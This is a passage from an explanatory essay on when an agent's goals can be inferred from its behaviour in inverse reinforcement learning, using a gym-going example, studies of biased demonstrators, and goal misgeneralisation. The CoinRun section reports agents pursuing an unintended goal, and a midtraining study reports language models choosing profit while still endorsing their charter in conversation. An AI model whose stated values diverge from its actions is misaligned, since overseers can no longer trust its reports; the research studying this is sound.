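They rule out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Suppose the reward function depends on an unknown number θ, such as how much someone likes chocolate. As θ increases, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least some fixed amount *c*. An action that has started to become less likely can then never become more likely again. Under this condition, the expected error has an upper bound:

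expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies.

The divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Hong and colleagues average it over the situations the person encounters. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error.

Ordinary behaviour can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees someone go up can't tell whether θ is low or high. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether the condition usually holds. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, because doubling every reward moves the reward function a long way without changing how it ranks policies. Two reward functions with tiny values can also be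 close together and rank policies in opposite orders.

When a person's discount factor differs from the one the observer assumes, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most proportional to the difference. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data. In the gym example, the observer would already have to know how much the gym is worth, so they couldn't choose an extreme value. The guarantee can also be weak. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it limits the divergence to 3.6, while mistaking the woman's 80% habit for a coin flip gives a divergence of only 0.19.

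Hong and colleagues also used data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program, the human policy, to imitate their pooled play, then tried to infer the pad's position from how the program played. They started with a model that assumed near-perfect play and mixed in more and more of the human policy. The estimate of the pad's position improved steadily, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward. This is encouraging, but the unknown goal was a single number between 0 and 1, and the researchers used the human policy to improve the model. An observer who doesn't know what people want would not have a human policy for each possible goal.

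### Building a bias into the model

If researchers know which bias a person has, they can include it in the behavioural model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1, a person would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

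Their examples are set in a small grid of streets with places to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model infers the person's tastes together with her beliefs about which places are open, how steeply she discounts the future, whether she foresees her own temptations, and how noisy her choices are.

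In one test, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour like Beth's. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought she prefers the café.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the margin of error reported by Evans and colleagues, 7 percentage points either way, is wide enough to allow an even split, and because the share of people who give an answer is a different quantity from a model's confidence in it. Their other experiments are better evidence that the model's inferences resemble people's. They asked 71 people to explain a trip like Alice's or Beth's without knowing the walker's tastes or beliefs, and the three most common kinds of explanation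 were also the three that the model rated highest. But all these experiments compare the model with human judgements, which may be wrong.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, avoided this problem by simulating the people, so they knew the true rewards. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and gave the observer the correct model of each. In small random environments with enough data, seven of the eight kinds led to better inferences than perfect rationality at one or more strengths of the irrationality, although they had expected rational people's rewards to be the easiest to infer.

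Irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's goals than rational behaviour when rational people with different goals do the same thing and irrational people don't. In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much she cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between the same two cars. Among drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead, those who cared most about speed tried to overtake by going off the road. The observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 25% when the driver planned seven steps ahead, which is no better than guessing, and about 50% when she planned three.

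The advantage depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated the irrational people as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. A short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a large one further away, and the observer then concludes that the large one isn't worth much more to her. An approximate model was often enough, though. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did one who modelled short-sightedness in the wrong way.

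### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one approach is to have a machine learn them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner. Any goal fits the observed behaviour under some planner, so they had to add assumptions. They assumed that each demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the observer knows the true rewards in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to rational.

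They simulated twelve demonstrators, some biased, some noisy and some both, who moved around grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then planned with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward they obtained:

| How the observer modelled the demonstrator | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
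| Assumed perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learned the planner, with the rewards of 7,000 tasks known | 90% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a rational one | 86% |
| Learned the planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but only with the extra assumptions. All these methods used the same kind of neural network, which plans only approximately. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, an exact planner obtained 98% of the possible reward, while the network with known rewards obtained 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

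That conclusion depends on the demonstrator. The exact planner, which assumed rationality, obtained at least 87% for every demonstrator without noise, including the biased ones, but only 9% for the noisy, Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. In these grids, ignoring noise could do more harm than ignoring a bias, perhaps because most of the biased demonstrators still ended up at the best square.

More recent research questions two assumptions behind this approach. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of imperfect people, including that of Evans and colleagues, assume that a person's policy stays the same, although people learn. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether an observer can identify a bias from behaviour at all, using the example of confirmation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to evidence for what one already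 believes. A biased user in one environment can produce the same observations as an unbiased user in a rescaled environment.

### Options the person didn't have

An observer can be right about how someone chooses but wrong about which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

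Freedman and colleagues simulated people walking through grids that contained lava, with 24 trials for each of five kinds of mistake about the available routes. They measured how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot often did equally well despite it. The averages were very different:

| What the robot got wrong | Average loss | Largest loss |
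|---|---|---|
| It added some options and missed others, but the person had the best one | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| It only added options, including the best one | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| It added some options, including the best one, and missed others | 2.06 | 24.7 |

In the last case, the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, the person wanted a short route with little lava, but her only two available routes were long and crossed a lot of it. She took the slightly better one. The robot's model of her options left out the worse route and included several shorter routes with less lava, which she couldn't take. Her route was the longest in the model and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that she preferred long routes with a lot of lava.

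Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a person had many options. A list of everything she could have done includes the options she rejected, so her choice won't look like the worst on the list. This makes a complete reversal less likely, but it doesn't help in the peanut example, where the robot wrongly included a packet that the shopper never saw.

A record can also leave out things that the person did see. In intensive care, for example, a doctor may change a treatment because of how a patient looks, which the database doesn't record. An observer who has only the database might conclude that the doctor has unusual priorities. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much such information might be missing, and applies it to simulations and real intensive-care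 records. The researchers can check the simulated results against the information they left out, but for the real doctors they would need some other way to find out what the doctors saw.

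## When does it matter that several explanations fit?

It matters when the explanations would lead the observer to do different things. He may want to copy the woman's behaviour in the conditions where he saw it, predict what she will do in new conditions, or act on her behalf. Ambiguity that is harmless for one of these uses can lead to serious mistakes in another.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

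Skalse and Abate express the condition formally. The observer's data are some function *f* of the true reward function, such as the woman's policy. He wants to work out another function *g* of it, such as the best plan for her next month. The use *g* tolerates the ambiguity of the data *f* if, for any two reward functions *R*₁ and *R*₂,

*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂).

All the reward functions that fit the data give the same answer, so the observer doesn't need to know which one is hers.

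Copying always passes this test, because *f* and *g* are then the same function. Any reward function that fits the woman's record will reproduce the 80% and 50% in it, whether or not it describes what she wants.

The ambiguity can also be harmless when someone acts on the woman's behalf, as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose a helper takes over her diary. Three reward functions fitted her habits, with the gym worth 0, 10 or −10 to her. Under all three, the plan with the highest total reward is to go to the gym one day and come home the next, for ever. The helper can therefore plan her weeks correctly without knowing whether she loves or hates setting out, provided that she is noisily rational with a discount factor of 0.9.

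If we know neither a person's goals nor her planner (how she turns goals into choices), explanations that predict the same choices can still imply different ways to help her. For example, a woman who pursues her health fairly well makes the same choices in every environment as a woman who wants to be ill but plans as if she wanted to be healthy. An observer could predict her choices using either explanation, but a helper would promote her health under the first and her illness under the second.

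### A fee and a last day

Now let the conditions change, in one of two ways. The gym might start charging a fee that costs the woman 1 unit of reward each time she sets off from home. Or she might be moving to another city tomorrow, so that today's choice has no effect on what comes later and only the immediate reward counts. The table shows how often each of the three women would go to the gym from home:

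| | Gym worth 0 | Gym worth 10 | Gym worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ordinary day, with the fee | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Last day | 80% | 0.05% | 99.997% |

The fee does no harm to the forecast. The three reward functions differ only by potential shaping, and they still do after the same fee is taken off each, so they still predict the same behaviour. (All three women would also leave the gym less often, on 36% of days instead of 50%, because going back would cost them another fee.)

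The forecasts for the last day are very different. The first woman enjoys the outing itself, so she goes as often as ever. The second hates setting off, which has a reward of −9.22, compared with −1.61 for staying in. She used to go because it let her come home afterwards, which she can't do on the last day. Her chance of going is therefore exp(−9.22) / (exp(−9.22) + exp(−1.61)), or about 0.05%.

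A helper deciding whether to drive her to the gym that day can at least compare the possible losses. If only the first two women are possible, he should leave her at home, because the first woman would lose 1.39 by staying there, whereas the second would lose 7.61 by going out. If the third woman is also possible, driving her becomes the safer choice, because she could lose 10.39 by staying at home. Since the gym could be worth any number, either choice could lead to an arbitrarily large loss unless the helper assumes some limit on how extreme her rewards can be.

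### How small a change is enough?

Skalse and Abate prove that no change is small enough to be safe in general. Take any behaviour at all, and change the transitions or the discount factor as little as you like. Among the reward functions that fitted the behaviour before the change, there are pairs that disagree about as much as two reward functions can, ranking policies in practically opposite orders. (For the discount factor, this requires only that some action affects where the agent ends up.)

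One of their examples is a walker on a slippery grid. When she tries to step right, she lands directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one walker gets 3 points for landing directly right and nothing for the diagonals, while another loses 1 point for landing directly right and gets 2 for either diagonal. For each walker, landing on the left earns the same points with the opposite sign. Both average 1 point per attempt to go right, so they behave identically. If the ice melts and every step goes where the walker intends, the first still heads right, but the second goes left, because stepping right now loses her a point and stepping left gains her one.

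A tiny change does great damage only if the inferred rewards are extreme, as with the observer who assumed a slightly wrong discount factor. An observer who can exclude some reward functions in advance may therefore be much better off. If he knows that the walker cares only about the direction she tries to go in, the example with the ice can't arise. But he has to know this from something other than the record, because the record fits whether or not it is true.

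### The Lucas critique

In the 1970s the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people take policy into account when they choose and will choose differently when it changes. His main example was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which might disappear once a government tried to exploit it. This argument is known as the Lucas critique. An observer who expects the woman to go to the gym on 80% of days whatever happens makes the mistake Lucas described.

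The usual remedy is to forecast from people's estimated preferences instead of their past behaviour, as economists did for the Danish car tax. The last day shows how badly such forecasts can fail if the estimated preferences are wrong.

Fixing the reward for a reference option at zero is harmless in a one-off choice, but *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) warns that it is not harmless when people look ahead. With spending tomorrow at home as the reference option, the woman's reward was 2.21 for going to the gym and 0 for staying in, which implies that she will go on 90% of last days. Her behaviour is equally consistent with 80% or 0.05%. The 90% figure comes entirely from what seems like mere bookkeeping, the decision about which reward to set to zero.

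*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that the assumed distribution of the hidden influences on each choice affects the forecast both directly and through the inferred preferences.

When a policy adds a known cost to one option, such as a fee, and changes nothing else in the environment, all the preferences that fit give the same forecast, so the economist doesn't have to find the true ones. Some tax changes are close to this, although the economist still needs to know how much people value a unit of money. It is much harder to forecast the effects of a policy that changes what people's actions lead to, or how far ahead it makes sense for them to plan.

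### Two models of the same treatment

So far the observer has been unsure what the agent wants. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine a case where the observer knows what the agent wants but is unsure how it thinks the world works. To make the observer's task easier, they assume that the agent always takes the action with the best expected result according to its internal model, and that this model is exactly right about the results of every action in the training environment. They ask how far the agent's behaviour in training determines what it will do in other environments.

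In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to cure as many patients as possible. The patients fall into five equally common groups, which nobody can observe directly. Groups 1 and 4 have good blood pressure and the others don't. The doctors then want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Here are two internal models, A and B, that the system might have:

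| Group | Cured in training by | Cured with the second drug, according to A | Cured with the second drug, according to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| Share cured by 0 and by 1 | 40% and 60% | 20% and 80% | 80% and 40% |

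Both models are correct about training, where treatment 1 cures more people, so a system with either model chooses treatment 1. With the second drug, a system with model A still chooses treatment 1, but one with model B switches to treatment 0. The models agree about groups 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was good anyway, but disagree about groups 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen with good blood pressure.

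Bellot and colleagues also work out exactly when an observer can rule an action out. In this example, he can be sure that the system won't choose treatment *b* if there is another treatment *a* for which

P(good pressure and cured by *a*) > P(good pressure and cured by *b*) + P(poor pressure).

All of these probabilities come from training. The left-hand side is the worst result *a* could have with the second drug, if *a* failed for everyone whose blood pressure used to be poor. The right-hand side is the best result *b* could have, if *b* cured all of them. Treatment 1 could therefore cure from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. No other test could rule out more from the same data, because whenever the inequality fails for every alternative, some model that fits the training data makes *b* the best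 choice.

The test is easier to pass when training resembled the new situation. Suppose 90% of patients had good blood pressure in training, and among them treatment 1 cured everyone and treatment 0 cured half. With the second drug, treatment 1 would cure at least 90% and treatment 0 at most 55%, so the observer could be certain that the system would choose treatment 1. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what, can never rule anything out.

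To see how far these results depend on the assumptions, we can summarise the observer's knowledge as a lower limit on how much better the system expects treatment 1 to be than treatment 0. A limit above zero would rule out treatment 0, and a limit of −1 means he knows nothing.

| What the observer assumes | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| The internal model is exactly right about training | −0.4 |
| It may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of error | −0.55 |
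| The system pursues its own idea of health, which it applies to at least 90% of the patients recorded as cured | −0.64 |
| The system's idea of health may have nothing to do with the records | −1 |

Prediction gets worse gradually as the first two assumptions weaken, but it becomes impossible when nothing connects the agent's goal with what the observer measures. However, these limits allow for every causal model that fits, even very contrived ones. A real system's training may make model A far more likely than model B, and the theorem doesn't account for how likely each one is.

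A system that handles more situations well also reveals more about itself through its behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that, under mild conditions, an agent that responds perfectly to every local change in its environment reveals the whole causal model of whatever affects its success. Few agents respond that well, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only at a few critical steps. It also proves that observing a policy isn't in general enough to determine the model behind it.

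Bellot and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whether an agent considers its own decisions fair or harmful. For example, they count a decision as fair to a man if the agent's model predicts the same result for him if he had been a woman. The observer sees only what happened to him as a man. The agent's prediction for him as a woman could be anything, so the agent's behaviour can't show that it considers its decisions unfair or that it considers them nearly fair.

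They say that perceived harm can't be inferred from behaviour either, but this is too strong, since they also prove that behaviour sets limits on it. They count a treatment as harming a patient if he would have done better on the other one. Suppose that in training, treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 fails to cure 40%. If the patients treatment 0 would cure are the same ones treatment 1 would fail to cure, treatment 1 harms 40% of patients. If treatment 1 would also cure everyone whom treatment 0 would cure, it harms nobody. Going by the cure rates alone, the system could believe that treatment 1 harms any share of patients from 0 to 40%, but no more.

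### A coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity arises in trained machine learning systems. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

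The new levels didn't show which goal the agent had either, because it might have been heading for the wall at the end and not simply to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept going right. But the part of the agent that estimates how well things are going gave its highest values just before the wall. Those estimates fitted a goal of reaching the wall, even though the agent's actions fitted a goal of moving right, and neither goal involved the coin.

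An agent's score can hide which goal it learned. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had trained with the coin on the right still got the coin in 59% of levels where it could be elsewhere. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than at pursuing the coin.

A little more variety in training made a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did far better when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

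Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain when ordinary training can fail in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and a wrong one call for different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 in average score, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may settle on that goal. They prove that another kind of training avoids this. In it, an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is largest, meaning its score falls furthest below the best possible. An agent pursuing the wrong goal would soon face levels where it scores badly. In their experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal. The method also needs a correct reward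 in the rare levels where the goals differ, which designers may not have considered.

Researchers have influenced which goal a language model adopts when several fit the same behaviour. Anthropic trained one copy of a model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. It then trained both copies identically on the preferences themselves. When the copies later had to choose between works of art, means of transport or clothes, each one's choices matched the value in its own documents.

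This influence may be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had language models choose which crew to send on a trading voyage. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then trained them all on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, these figures fell to 13% and 46%. The charter models now mostly chose profit, but in conversation they still endorsed the charter about as often as those that followed it.

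## What further evidence or assumptions narrow the set of explanations?

Observing the same agent in different environments usually narrows the set of explanations most, because reward functions that predict the same choices in one environment often predict different choices in another. Researchers with data from only one environment often add an assumption that leaves a single explanation. Some of these assumptions are claims about the agent, while others are only a way to pick one explanation out of many. Researchers can replace some assumptions with data on people's answers to questions and how long they take to decide, but interpreting these data requires other assumptions.

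### Experiments with new environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a perfectly rational agent whose reward depends only on its state. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, would not change the agent's behaviour in any environment. They call this representational unidentifiability and consider it harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity between reward functions that predict the same behaviour in the environments tried so far but different behaviour in some other environment.

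In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Another square, *y*, might be worth nothing to the agent, or just less than *x*. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, then *y* is worth something, and the experimenter can roughly estimate how much from the distances.

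An experimenter who could set up any environment would need few experiments. Suppose a woman can be at a café, at the gym or at home. The experimenter first makes her choose which of two places to stay in forever, repeats this with other pairs, and finds that she likes the café best and home least. He then offers her either the gym for certain or a gamble between the café and home. If she takes the gamble only when the chance of the café is above 70%, the gym is worth 0.7 on a scale where home is 0 and the café is 1. One experiment can test many places at once, and each experiment halves the uncertainty, so about 30 experiments would measure 1,000 places to within a thousandth of the scale.

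No experiment can rule out a reward of zero for everything, so Amin and Singh assume that the agent cares about something.

Few experimenters have such power. Amin and Singh prove that, when only some environments are available, always trying the one guaranteed to rule out the most explanations is nearly as good as the best possible plan. They also simulated mazes with 100 squares, of which one was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best of many attempts to infer these rewards from a single maze still had an error of more than 5.

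In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Each task has a known reward, such as points for parking a car, and the person also has preferences that stay the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers. If the machine can choose the tasks, it can vary the known reward until the person changes her behaviour, which shows how strongly she holds those preferences. The known reward also sets the scale for measuring them, so only an added constant remains undetermined.

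If the machine can't choose the tasks, it may never learn her reward function, because the same task might come up every day. In that case, one demonstration shows it what to do, so it doesn't need to learn the whole function. Amin and colleagues prove that, whatever the sequence of tasks, the number of serious mistakes has a limit that grows roughly with the square of the number of states. After each mistake, the person shows the machine what she would have done, which rules out a share of the remaining candidates. Someone still has to notice the mistakes and bear their consequences.

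### What a last day reveals

For noisily rational agents, Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough. The gym example shows why. Let *D* be the value of the gym minus the value of home, which is the one number that the woman's ordinary choices leave open. On an ordinary day at home, the value gap between going and staying is 1.39, made up of two parts:

1.39 = (reward for going − reward for staying) + 0.9 × *D*.

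On the day before she moves to another city, her choice no longer affects the future, so the second part disappears. If she still goes on 80% of such days, the immediate rewards account for the whole gap and *D* is 0, as in reward function A, under which she enjoys the outing. If she goes on only 50%, the immediate rewards are equal and *D* is 1.54, as in reward function B.

The observer can check his assumptions against her choices at the gym. If she leaves home on 80% of last days, she must leave the gym on 50%, and if she leaves home on 50%, she must leave the gym on 80%. If she left each place on 80% of last days, no reward function would fit, and he would know that one of his assumptions was wrong. In a single environment some reward function always fits, so he could never find this out.

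The general condition compares the changes to the rewards that each environment fails to reveal. Suppose the environments have discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ and transitions *T*₁ and *T*₂. A change goes unnoticed in both if it is potential shaping in both, which means that there are functions *w*₁ and *w*₂ for which

*w*₁(*s*) − γ₁ Σ *T*₁(*s*′|*s*,*a*) *w*₁(*s*′) = *w*₂(*s*) − γ₂ Σ *T*₂(*s*′|*s*,*a*) *w*₂(*s*′) for every state and action.

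If this equation can hold only when *w*₁ or *w*₂ is constant, the two environments together determine the reward function up to an added constant. The equation applies to every state and action but has only two unknowns for each state, so the condition usually holds when different actions lead to sufficiently different states.

An end date can narrow the explanations just as much if her wants don't change from day to day. Cao and colleagues also show that an observer who repeatedly saw the woman's choices over the last two days of a membership could recover her rewards up to a constant, provided he knew what each place was worth to her afterwards. Her choices on the last day show how the rewards compare within each place, and her choices the day before show how much better it is for her to end up in one place than in the other.

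Some changes don't help identify *D*. A gym fee, for example, reduces attendance by the same amount whatever *D* is. But the fee can fix the units of reward. If a £1 charge reduces attendance from 80% to 73%, then £1 is worth one unit of reward to her.

Small changes in her discount factor are also poor evidence. Suppose it is 0.9 in one period and 0.89 in a second. If she stays at the gym on 50.5% of days in the second period and the observer records 50%, his estimate of *D* can be wrong by about 0.9. The same error on last days would shift the estimate by about 0.02.

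All of this assumes that she wants the same things in both environments, which can be doubtful in just the cases that seem most informative. For example, she may go to the gym on her last day because she wants to say goodbye.

### Several experts and well-chosen environments

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn Cao and colleagues' condition into a test that a computer can run on the transitions and discount factors, and extend it to three or more experts who share a reward function. They also show that no number of experts is enough when part of the situation changes by itself, such as the weather or the stock market. If the woman hates rain equally wherever she is, her hatred never affects where she goes, so nobody could discover it from her choices in any of these environments. Someone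 could still predict her choices without knowing that she hates rain, but it would matter in deciding whether to move her to a drier city.

An observer may not need the exact reward function. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward function that fits the behaviour of two experts leads to the best policy in a third environment.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight of an object but needs a skilled person for each demonstration. The method first tries every available environment in turn. Once it has a reliable initial estimate of the reward, it picks the environment that should reveal the most about the parts that are still uncertain.

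After that warm-up, the loss from planning with the inferred reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. But in a new environment, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations are collected in the available ones, because the new environment may depend on parts of the reward that none of them reveal.

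In tests with 100 random mazes, active selection did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes. With every goal out of reach, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the reachable squares equally. The tested version skipped the warm-up, so it lacks the guarantee. The guarantee also requires a small number of states and an expert who is noisily rational with a known noise level, although a slightly wrong model of the expert adds only a limited error. No set of environments would help if the planner were completely unknown.

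### Assumptions that pick one answer

With data from only one environment, researchers often add an assumption. Here is what some common ones imply about the woman who goes to the gym on 80% of days and leaves it on 50%:

| Assumption | *D*, the gym's value minus home's | How often she goes on a last day |
|---|---|---|
| Spending tomorrow at home always earns 0 | −0.92 | 90% |
| Rewards depend only on where she is | No reward function fits | No forecast |
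| As few rewards as possible differ from 0 | Six answers, from −9.16 to 1.54 | 50% to 99.99% |
| Both places have the same value | 0 | 80% |
| Each reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.22, give or take 0.74 | 63% to 86% |

Kang calls setting a reference option's reward to zero a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which choices the model can explain. On its own, it adds no information about the woman, so the 90% forecast can't be trusted. The assumption does add information if the reference option's reward is actually known. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, for example, the reference option was replacing the engine, which has a known cost. By contrast, Amin and colleagues set the reward of a single reference state to zero, which removes only the added constant, and that constant never affects behaviour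 in their tasks.

Assuming that rewards depend only on the state means assuming that the woman doesn't care about the outing itself. Her behaviour contradicts this. If she left the gym on 20% of days instead of 50%, a reward of this type would fit, and it would be unique up to a constant, with the gym worth 1.54 more per day than home. That fit would be some evidence for the assumption, because no reward of this type fits most pairs of frequencies.

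Even then, the answer is unique only if the environment links the states in the right way. If the states distinguish odd days from even days, raising every reward on odd days and lowering every reward on even days to compensate would never change what she does. Kang examines adversarial IRL, a popular method designed to separate the reward from potential shaping automatically. The method succeeds only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are predictable, the states are suitably linked and training is completed perfectly. Otherwise it may recover only the logarithm of the policy, which the observer could have calculated from the choice frequencies.

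Sparsity is a preference for reward functions with few non-zero numbers or few changes, on the grounds that they are simpler. In the gym example, it doesn't produce a single answer, because six reward functions have exactly two non-zero rewards and none has fewer. These six include B and a version of A with a constant subtracted. In another, the reward is 0 for staying in either place, 9.63 for setting off for the gym and −8.25 for coming home.

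Favouring explanations in which rewards rarely change can be more informative. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent's rewards vary from one period to the next and look for an explanation with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the last period, keeping the rewards constant for as long as it can. If people's wants do rarely change, the method makes use of that fact, and the membership example shows how much constant wants can reveal. The algorithm will wrongly describe people whose wants drift a little every day. Shehab and colleagues note that there is generally no consensus on how to select one reward function from the set.

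Maximum-entropy IRL is named after a principle for choosing probabilities. An observer who knows only some averages, such as how often the woman trains, adopts the most spread-out probabilities that match them. This principle leads to the exponential rule for noisy choice, which is a claim about her behaviour. The rule doesn't select a goal, because all the reward functions that fit give her choices the same probability. Selecting one requires a further step, such as treating both places as equally valuable. That step would be informative if she ignored the future, but otherwise it only picks one reward function to stand for all those that fit.

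Bayesian IRL starts with a prior probability for each reward function and updates it as choices come in. It can exclude every reward function that doesn't fit the choices, but the data multiply the prior probabilities of all those that do fit by the same factor, so their relative probabilities never change. With the prior in the table, an observer who had watched the woman forever would still be unsure of *D* by about 0.74 either way. With a prior standard deviation of 10, he would be unsure by 7.4. A prior adds information if it comes from knowledge of people, for example that few of them dread coming home. The advantage of Bayesian IRL over the other rules is that it shows the remaining uncertainty. Rolland and colleagues count Bayesian, maximum-entropy and widest-margin methods among the heuristics that can't guarantee finding the true reward.

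### Asking people what they prefer

Besides watching what someone does, an observer can ask which of two courses of action she prefers. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that ambiguity can remain even after unlimited comparisons of this kind, as it can after unlimited demonstrations. How much the answers narrow the set of explanations depends on which questions the observer asks.

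In the gym example, we could ask the woman whether she would rather find herself at the gym or at home tomorrow morning. She never faces that choice in real life, because she has to travel to the gym, and her answer would show whether *D* is positive or negative. Asking whether she prefers an outing to the gym and back or two days at home would add nothing, because her choices already show that the outing is better by 2.21. We could also ask what she would do if she were moving away tomorrow, which would be a hypothetical version of the last day.

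The observer has to assume that she answers sincerely, knows herself and understands the question as he does. If he asks whether she likes going to the gym, she may think only of the trip and answer about the immediate reward. She may instead think of everything that follows, including coming home, and then her answer repeats what her choices have already shown. Manski recommended asking people what they expect, to separate their beliefs from their wants, but this requires similar assumptions about honesty and care.

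### What response times add

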